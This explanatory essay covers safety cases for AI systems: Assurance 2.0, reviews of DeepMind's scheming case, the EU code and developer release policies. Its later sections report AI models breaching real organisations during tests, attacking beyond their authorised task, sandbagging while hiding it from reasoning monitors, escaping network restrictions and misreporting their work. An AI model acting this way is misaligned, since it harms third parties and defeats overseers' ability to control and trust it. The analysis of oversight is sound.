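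Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way to write a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) object in *Assurance 2.0* that the sub-claims in ordinary cases often only suggest that the top claim is true, and they want the sub-claims to guarantee it wherever possible. In the water plant's case, the guarantee depends on the last row of the table. Without that row, the other sub-claims could all be true while the AI poisoned people through a second chlorine pump that had no circuit. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an addition a side claim. If the writers don't yet have evidence for one, they leave it in the case, visibly unsupported, as a reminder.

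The method also requires writers to ask whether their evidence would look different if the claim were false. One formula for this, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

weight = (chance if true − chance if false) ÷ (chance if true + chance if false)

Suppose the evidence that the cut-off circuit works is an inspector's signature. The inspector would sign for a working circuit 95% of the time, but also for a broken one 90% of the time because the fault is hidden inside a box. The weight is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03, so the signature is very weak evidence. A live test that a working circuit passes 95% of the time and a broken one passes 5% of the time has a weight of 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating the weight, because they think a rough judgement of low, medium or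 high is enough to catch weak evidence.

Writers record every defeater they find and how they dealt with it. They may also ask another team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater to make its case.

The search can stop when the case is "indefeasible", meaning its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified, no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion, and somebody has consciously accepted the rest. The water plant's first draft would have failed this test because of the unmeasured 1%.

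Bloomfield and Rushby also show how quickly confidence falls as an argument grows. Suppose the utility's engineers are 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims. If their doubts are unrelated, they should be only 0.95⁴, or 81%, sure that all four are true. With 15 sub-claims, that would fall to 46%. If the doubts may be related, the engineers can add the four 5% doubts to get a total of at most 20%, which leaves them at least 80% sure of all four. A board that sees 95% beside every line could easily assume that the figure applies to the whole case.

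These calculations are only as reliable as the figures that go into them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and showed that all of them could give implausible results. Assurance 2.0 avoids some of this problem by requiring stricter logic, but the 95% figure is still a matter of judgement.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

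Few AI companies have published a safety case detailed enough for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both an exceptional ability to act covertly and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini didn't have enough of these abilities.

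*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people reviewed this argument, working about one day a week for three months with only limited contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield was on the team, so the review demonstrates the method but isn't an independent test of it.

| What the reviewers asked for | What they found |
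|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | It was unclear whether DeepMind used the case to approve a release or wrote it only as research |
| A definition of severe harm | The case had none, so the reviewers wrote their own |
| A description of the system | It was unclear whether the "model" included memory, tools and safeguards |
| A description of where people would use it | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
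| A hazard list and targets for reducing the risk | The case had three informal threat descriptions and no numerical targets |
| How long the case remains valid | It covered "immediate successors" within four months, but nothing measurable would end it sooner |
| An assessment of the remaining doubts | DeepMind listed doubts but neither quantified them nor explained why they were acceptable |

The reviewers' last finding matters most to anyone who has to accept a risk. DeepMind itself listed several defeaters but said that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed this meant that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. They concluded that nobody can accept a case's residual risks while its defeaters are unanswered. This is reasonable, because the risk owner wouldn't know how large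 a risk she was accepting. The equivalent at the water plant would be admitting that nobody had measured shared failures, then approving the system without working out what would happen if the 1% figure was wrong.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional covert ability, pointing out that ordinary mistakes have caused enormous losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike losses meet that threshold, but they came from an accident rather than a deliberate act, so they count more against DeepMind's broad top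 claim, which covered any severe harm, than against a narrower claim about scheming.

The reviewers say they judged DeepMind's case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may seem harsh if DeepMind wrote the case only as research. They also praise DeepMind for publishing it and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. Their standard is still right for a company that wants to rely on DeepMind's argument when deploying the model.

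Such a company could learn a lot from a much shorter review. The reviewers listed their doubts after a first reading, and those lists already included many of the problems they later analysed in detail. The slower work had mixed results. Two members who weighed the test evidence found the exercise valuable, but its outputs weren't directly useful.

A utility may not have a developer's safety case to review. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases for their models as components. They say customers would benefit from having these, because they could build them into their own safety cases. The utility can still ask the maker of a small dosing controller for a safety case before signing a contract.

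### How older industries would judge these cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared recent safety cases for frontier AI with practice in older industries. Their main criticism is that AI researchers mostly argue about a finished model at the moment of release, and count it as safe because its developer tested it and didn't find a serious problem. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case in these older industries begins with development and continues until the system is retired.

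For the water plant, this means asking, preferably before training, whether the dosing model's training data includes floods. The utility also has to plan how it will eventually remove the model.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers often justify safety cases by saying that nuclear power and aviation use them. That comparison no longer supports the researchers if they drop the methods those industries use. These methods include a log of every hazard and what people did about it, a risk owner who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and the ALARP principle.

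ALARP is harder to apply to the most extreme AI risks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity, and therefore the risk, would seem infinite. The top claim in their sample argument is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, which would be difficult to prove because it is absolute. The comparison works better for a deployer such as the utility, which can state how bad the worst overdose would be.

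### What a score below a threshold leaves out

A safety case can have all the right headings and still rest on a very thin argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system. Testing and field data produce a risk score of 0.18, and the organisation considers the system acceptable because the score is below the threshold.

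The numbers have no units. The 0.18 could be the share of tests the system failed, or a score somebody made up by combining several ratings. If both numbers were yearly chances of a fatal overdose, a threshold of 0.25 would allow one every four years on average, which is 125 times the water plant's limit.

The comparison also leaves out how uncertain the score is. If the system failed 9 of 50 tests, its score would be 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.31, so the true failure rate could well be above the threshold. If it failed 90 of 500, the score would be the same, but the interval would be about 0.15 to 0.22, entirely below the threshold.

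An average can also hide a dangerous condition. A system that fails 5% of tests on ordinary days and 90% during floods would fail about 18% overall if 15% of the tests covered floods. A utility could restrict the system to ordinary days, but only if somebody reported the two results separately.

Lee and colleagues use the example only to illustrate statistical reasoning. They later describe a fuller version, which includes a definition of each measure, the organisation's reasons for choosing that threshold, the uncertainty, a worst-case analysis and an independent review. If there are several scores, the organisation decides how to combine them before seeing the results.

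Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how difficult this is even with better information. A government used an AI system in place of one of the two people who evaluate suppliers' bids. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between two human reviewers averaged 3.0%, compared with 2.8% for a human and the AI. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was at least as consistent as the old one, and that its inconsistency was below a 5% limit.

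If the percentages are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid, which is far too small to show that either process is better. The 5% limit is also loose for a claim of "at least as reliable". An AI that was inconsistent with its human colleague in 5% of cases would be at the limit, but its rate of inconsistency would be two-thirds higher than a second human's.

Vague criteria are common. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many claim a system is no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had shown that the baseline was safe.

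### Whether safety cases become paperwork

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that there was little evidence about whether safety cases work, which weakens the argument that AI developers should copy them from other industries.

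The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which engineers completed in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). When the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

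Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. A utility with 40 years of safe manual dosing could easily make the same mistake when it writes a safety case for an AI system.

Supporters of safety cases have several replies. Assurance 2.0 includes a search for defeaters and allows for a countercase. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" to change how people thought about them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases.

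A similar argument has begun about AI. Feakins and colleagues cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases harm people's reasoning and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that a case becomes "paper safety" if its writers detach it from the work of finding and reducing hazards.

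These replies explain how to write a better safety case, but they don't show that an organisation under pressure will write one. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. An external reviewer or a countercase team could fail in the same way if its managers want a quick approval. A utility can reduce this danger by choosing reviewers with no stake in the launch date and giving them the authority to delay it. It could also put a few deliberate errors in the draft to check whether the reviewers have read it.

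### The UN rules on automated driving

Carmakers will soon have to provide something very close to a safety case for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must provide "structured evidence" that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Evidence organised to support a safety claim makes up most of a safety case, though Xinhua doesn't use that term or say whether manufacturers must also set out the argument linking their evidence to the conclusion.

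WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product. Manufacturers must show that their tests, including any simulations, are credible, and they must monitor the vehicles in use and report how they perform. The vehicles must also record safety data. These requirements are much closer to the lifelong approach that Feakins and colleagues want than to a single decision at release.

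The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, much like the British standard for self-driving cars, but they don't define "unreasonable risk" as a number.

AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use, doesn't include this mutual recognition. A clear written argument matters more where a regulator has to rely on another country's decision. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, although WAM reported that this would take only about a month.

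### Checking assumptions after approval

A safety case describes a system at one point in time, so it can become false even if its text doesn't change. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case recommends writing down in advance which conditions would invalidate the case, which events require a new review, and how information from daily use reaches the people who maintain the case.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about surroundings that the developer can't control, such as the river at the water plant. Improving the document can't remove this doubt, but the utility can monitor the conditions the argument depends on.

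| Assumption | How the utility checks it | What it does if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hasn't changed the model | A daily check of a short code that changes whenever the software does | Operators set the dose until the utility approves the new version |
| The river is within the tested range | Continuous readings of flow and cloudiness | Operators set the dose until the river returns to normal |
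| The circuit works | A monthly test | Operators set the dose until staff repair it |
| The AI and the circuit share no equipment | An inspection after any maintenance | Operators set the dose until staff separate them |
| The AI orders a dangerous dose at most once in 11 years | A log of every time the circuit trips | One trip starts a review, and two in a year end the approval |

The last rule is based on how likely trips are if the claim is true. If the AI orders a dangerous dose once in 11 years on average, there is a 9% chance of at least one in any given year, so one trip is a warning but doesn't show that the claim is false. The chance of two or more in a given year is only about 0.4%, so two trips in a year are strong evidence that the AI is worse than the utility assumed.

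Few AI safety cases include anything like this. In the review by Lee and colleagues, no more than 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

### When an assumption turns out to be false

Two incidents in 2026 show how much can depend on an assumption that nobody is checking. AI companies test their models' hacking skills in environments that are supposed to be isolated from real systems, and the safety of these tests depends heavily on that isolation.

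Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Separately, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

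The assumption of isolation had therefore been false for about nine days before OpenAI knew, and the victim had noticed the attack first. Dykstra calls the delay before anyone realises that old evidence no longer holds "invalidation latency". In this case, the delay lasted until after the harm was over. The error was in a statement about the models' surroundings, so a better-written argument about the models themselves would not have helped.

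The water utility makes a similar assumption when it says that the cut-off circuit has no connection to the network. A contractor may have added one since an engineer last checked. The utility should have somebody other than the installer inspect the wiring regularly. It should also prefer a circuit with no network socket to one whose network connection is switched off, because it is easier to switch on a connection by mistake than to add a socket by mistake.

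### Approving an updated model

An update to the AI is the most predictable reason for a safety case to lapse. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on models owned by another company, which may change them without notice. The utility's contract should therefore require the developer to announce every update and let the utility refuse or postpone it.

Reviewing every update from the beginning would be slow, and the delay could keep a useful correction out of service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. Under guidance that it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

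- A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that each change must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan usually needs a new application, and the manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

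This approach has the same advantage as choosing an acceptance criterion before estimating the risk. The manufacturer has to define a good result before it has an updated product it wants to sell. The weakness is that someone has to foresee both the change and what could go wrong with it. A plan might let a manufacturer retrain a model on new patients as long as the model remains as accurate as before, but not require a test for the one group of patients whose results get worse.

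A plan for the water plant could allow the developer to retrain the dosing model on new data, but not to add a new sensor or raise the maximum dose. It would also have to specify how the developer would collect the safety case's 33 plant-years of evidence for the new version, since the old version's record doesn't transfer to a retrained neural network. A developer with 400 customers could collect that much in a month by running the new version alongside the old one without letting it control anything. But a month of summer data would provide little evidence about winter floods, so the utility might approve the update for summer conditions only.

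### Withdrawing the system

When a safety case lapses, the utility no longer has a good reason to believe that the risk is acceptable. A lapse doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, and managers may be tempted to keep it running while they investigate, especially if it has been saving money. The utility should therefore decide in advance which events end the approval, and require a new signature to keep the system running after any of them.

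The utility also has to decide how quickly to stop using the AI. If the circuit fails its monthly test, the operators should take over at once, because nothing else reliably prevents a dangerous dose. If the developer announces that it will stop supporting the model in a year, the utility can plan to phase it out. A night operator who switches the AI off should face no penalty if the alarm turns out to be false.

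Withdrawing the AI has its own risks, because operators who are out of practice would take over just when something unusual was happening. The safety case should therefore include evidence that operators can run the plant without the AI, such as results from recent practice sessions. If the utility can't provide that evidence, it can't count on withdrawal as a safeguard, and it should say so in the safety case before the risk owner signs.

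## How AI developers decide to release a model

The company that built the hypothetical water plant's dosing system knows the system will control chlorine pumps. A company that develops a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, sells the same product to hospitals, banks and utilities, and its staff can't know how all of these work. By releasing the model, the company accepts risk on behalf of every sector. This includes risk to organisations that never use the model, because criminals could use it to attack them.

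OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists disruption of industrial control systems and a major intrusion into international financial systems among the catastrophes that the company's safeguards have to prevent. OpenAI's decision to release a model could therefore harm a water utility that has never bought anything from the company.

But the release decision covers few of the things that could go wrong at that utility. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on powerful models, deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An overdose that killed five people would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI could therefore follow its policy fully without finding out whether its model was safe enough for the plant.

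### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The water plant's limit of one fatal overdose in 500 years is a risk threshold, because it defines how much harm is acceptable and how often. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about. But estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable to base a release decision on, and developers can much more easily test whether a model can do something dangerous. The paper therefore recommends that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out where the capability threshold should be, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold.

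An example with invented figures shows how this could work. A developer decides that its model may add at most one successful attack on a water utility per century, or 0.01 a year. It expects 50 criminal groups to make one attempt each per year. The chance that an attempt succeeds may then rise by no more than:

0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

Experts estimate that a model able to find unknown flaws in control software on its own would raise the chance of a successful attack by 0.2 percentage points. That ability becomes the capability threshold. A model that has it needs safeguards that prevent at least nine in ten of the extra successful attacks, which reduces the increase to 0.02 points or less.

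The developer makes the difficult risk estimate once, before it has a model to sell, and afterwards only has to test for the dangerous ability. But if the experts' estimate is ten times too low, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place, and testing the model won't reveal the mistake. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a strict risk threshold would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and they think regulators would have the most legitimacy to set one.

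Researchers found in 2024 that AI companies didn't appear to have clear limits on the harm they would accept. Without such limits, a developer can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs safeguards, but not how good those safeguards have to be.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules require developers to go further. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is one chapter of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. It applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", not to the systems that other companies build with them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the rules currently presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, according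 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The chapter's fourth commitment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is to specify criteria for acceptable risk, judge the model against them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. In practice this involves five steps:

1. The developer sets the criteria. For large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
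2. It adds a safety margin, which is the distance kept between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error in the estimate.
3. It judges whether each risk is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is.
4. It proceeds only if the answer is yes. Otherwise it has to add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again.
5. It explains the decision in a model report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to justify accepting the risk, describe the margin, say what would make the justification lapse, and explain how the company made the decision.

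The margin has to allow for three kinds of error: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a dangerous tier when it can solve 60% of a set of hacking problems. If weak testing could hide 10 percentage points and new tools could later add 15, the developer should treat the model as having reached that tier once it solves 35%. The water utility also added a margin when it required evidence for a rate of one dangerous order in 11 years instead of one in 5.5, because nobody had measured how often shared failures occur.

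The code requires an "appropriate" margin without specifying its size. The developer also chooses the limit, as under Article 9 of the AI Act. But the developer must explain its reasons in reports to a regulator, who can ask why a margin is 5 points rather than 25. The public sees less, because developers only have to publish summaries of these reports, and only where necessary to deal with the risks.

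Outside evaluators provide another check. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though, a developer doesn't have to use them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

### What three developers require of themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have their own policies. The Google DeepMind entry in this table refers to its September 2025 version.

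| | Who decides | What counts as sufficient | What competitors' conduct can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | Traditionally its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | A published Risk Report assesses the model's abilities, the threats, the safeguards and the overall risk | It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over competitors |
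| Google DeepMind | A governance body within the company | A safety case that this body finds adequate for each critical level of capability the model has reached | Its use of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

None of the entries in the middle column is a number. Google DeepMind comes closest to the practice of older industries because it requires a safety case, although the safety case it published on scheming didn't define severe harm.

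Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its policy once included a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to coordinate its speed. He also committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

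OpenAI's clause on rivals dates from April 2025 and drew headlines such as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Under its conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These clauses make some sense, because a company prevents little harm by withholding a dangerous ability that criminals can already get from another company. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a rival's unreliable model doesn't make anyone else's more reliable. The clauses could also set off a chain in which one company relaxes its rules because of a second, and a third then cites both. A water utility, by comparison, doesn't let its engineers raise the chlorine limit just because the next town has done so.

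### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either level, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but Astra was not involved in the attack.

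OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and took control of the computer. The security firm Irregular gave it 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't defeat any fully protected target. OpenAI could perhaps have used Irregular's result to argue for the lower level, but it chose Critical.

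OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It had considered two ways the model could cause severe harm: criminals might misuse it, or it might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added software that blocks them, and limited who can use the model's full abilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack by default, and 92% for vetted users in a programme called Daybreak Blue. By restricting access this way, a developer can decide separately whether to release a model and whether to release its most dangerous skill.

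The refusal rate OpenAI published for Astra is a test result, and OpenAI hasn't published a way to convert it into a chance of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real chance may be much lower, because the prompts were unusually difficult, the test left out the blocking software, and OpenAI can ban people who keep trying. Four outside firms that attacked the complete set of safeguards found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

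The evidence on unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the original task, and GPT-6.1 Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes continued after being told that the target was off limits.

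AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's test. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Together, the two results suggest that Astra's good behaviour depends heavily on the situation, which is a problem for a company that wants to use it in a situation neither AISI nor OpenAI tested.

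To catch what training misses, OpenAI relies partly on software that monitors the model's written reasoning and its actions. According to the system card, Astra is better than its predecessor at hiding things in that reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, software that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the model tried this on its own initiative, OpenAI writes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakness affects the whole approach, because capability thresholds depend on tests that show what a model can do. It matters more for the categories in which Astra scored below Critical than for its cyber rating, because Astra can't hide an ability it has already shown.

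OpenAI published its definition of Critical, many of the test results, the two routes to harm and several unflattering findings. The full Safeguards Report is internal, but the system card summarizes it. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then found the safeguards sufficient. The summary doesn't include the group's recommendation, an estimate of the remaining chance of severe harm, or a limit to compare it with. OpenAI says some details would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold a safeguard's weaknesses but not obviously a reason to withhold the limit.

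### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose its actions.

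Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off behind the pause. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but a model that keeps trying may also carry on when it should stop and ask. A utility would face the same problem with an AI agent that repaired faults in its control software. Persistence would help the agent finish difficult repairs, but it might also lead the agent to switch off an alarm if that were the only way left to finish.

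The published reasons describe the type of failure but not its size. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, didn't name the evaluations. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed the standard or failed badly.

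OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, this time without internet access. It had paused after a research model in training, separate from GPT-6.1 Astra, got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

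Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's new models reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests and concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the High level for helping to improve AI systems.

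According to OpenAI's own safety report, both models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they describe their work. This sounds similar to one of the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. There may be a good reason for the different decision, since the omissions might be milder or rarer than GPT-6.1 Astra's, and OpenAI says it is investigating them. But OpenAI hasn't published the pass mark, so nobody outside the company can check why one model failed and the next one passed.

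### Criticisms and the developers' replies

The most common criticism of these policies is that each company writes the rule, tests the model, judges the result and earns money from the release. It can also rewrite the rule. OpenAI's 2023 policy had four levels and allowed a release only if a model scored Medium or lower after accounting for safeguards. The 2025 version removed the two lower levels. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes this change as unfortunate because the full scale helped people think about how dangerous a model was. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy again because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In November, it was still using the High and Critical levels.

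Developers can fairly reply that old tests become less informative as models improve, so a policy that never changed would soon be useless. They can also point out that OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another while competing closely with Anthropic, which must have cost it money. Those decisions are better evidence of good faith than any wording in a policy, but they don't show that the standard for release is high enough.

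Another objection is that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards are sufficient. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, because the sections on safeguards don't set a required level of assurance, the policy "isn't much of a commitment". "Sufficiently minimize" could mean a 1 in 100 chance of failure or 1 in a million. OpenAI does leave something like a margin for error when it assesses abilities. It counted Astra's refusals to answer biology questions as correct answers, in case the refusals hid knowledge, and it tightened its controls as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Its published judgement that the safeguards are sufficient includes no comparable margin.

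Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, makes a similar complaint about the newest models. He praises OpenAI for reporting its bad results plainly, but he doesn't expect the extra monitoring to be enough when it matters most, because each version gets better at recognising tests and avoiding monitoring software. OpenAI answers that it uses several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm. But a model that recognises a test could invalidate the evidence for several layers at once, like a common-cause failure at the water plant.

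Judging each danger separately also hides the total risk. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of severe harm in each of three categories. If the risks are independent, the chance of severe harm in at least one category is about 3% a year. If four companies do the same, the chance that at least one of them causes severe harm is about 11%. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be far lower, but no company can calculate the total for its own models without estimating the risk in each category. The EU code calls for a judgement of overall risk, and Anthropic's Risk Reports include one. Neither covers the combined risk from several developers, which only a government could limit.

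### The safety case that deployers don't get

A carmaker that buys a braking chip can ask for a safety case written for the chip alone. The supplier doesn't know which car the chip will go into, so it states the conditions it has assumed, and the carmaker checks that its car meets them. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that frontier AI developers don't supply a comparable safety case for their models.

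A system card is the nearest substitute, and a deployer can learn a lot from one. Suppose the water utility wants an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to read suppliers' emails and update the maintenance plan. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's test attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside material. At that rate, if the agent faced 1,000 such attacks a year, about two would succeed. But OpenAI chose those attacks, and people who target water utilities may use others. The utility hasn't been told under what conditions the 99.79% would apply to its own emails.

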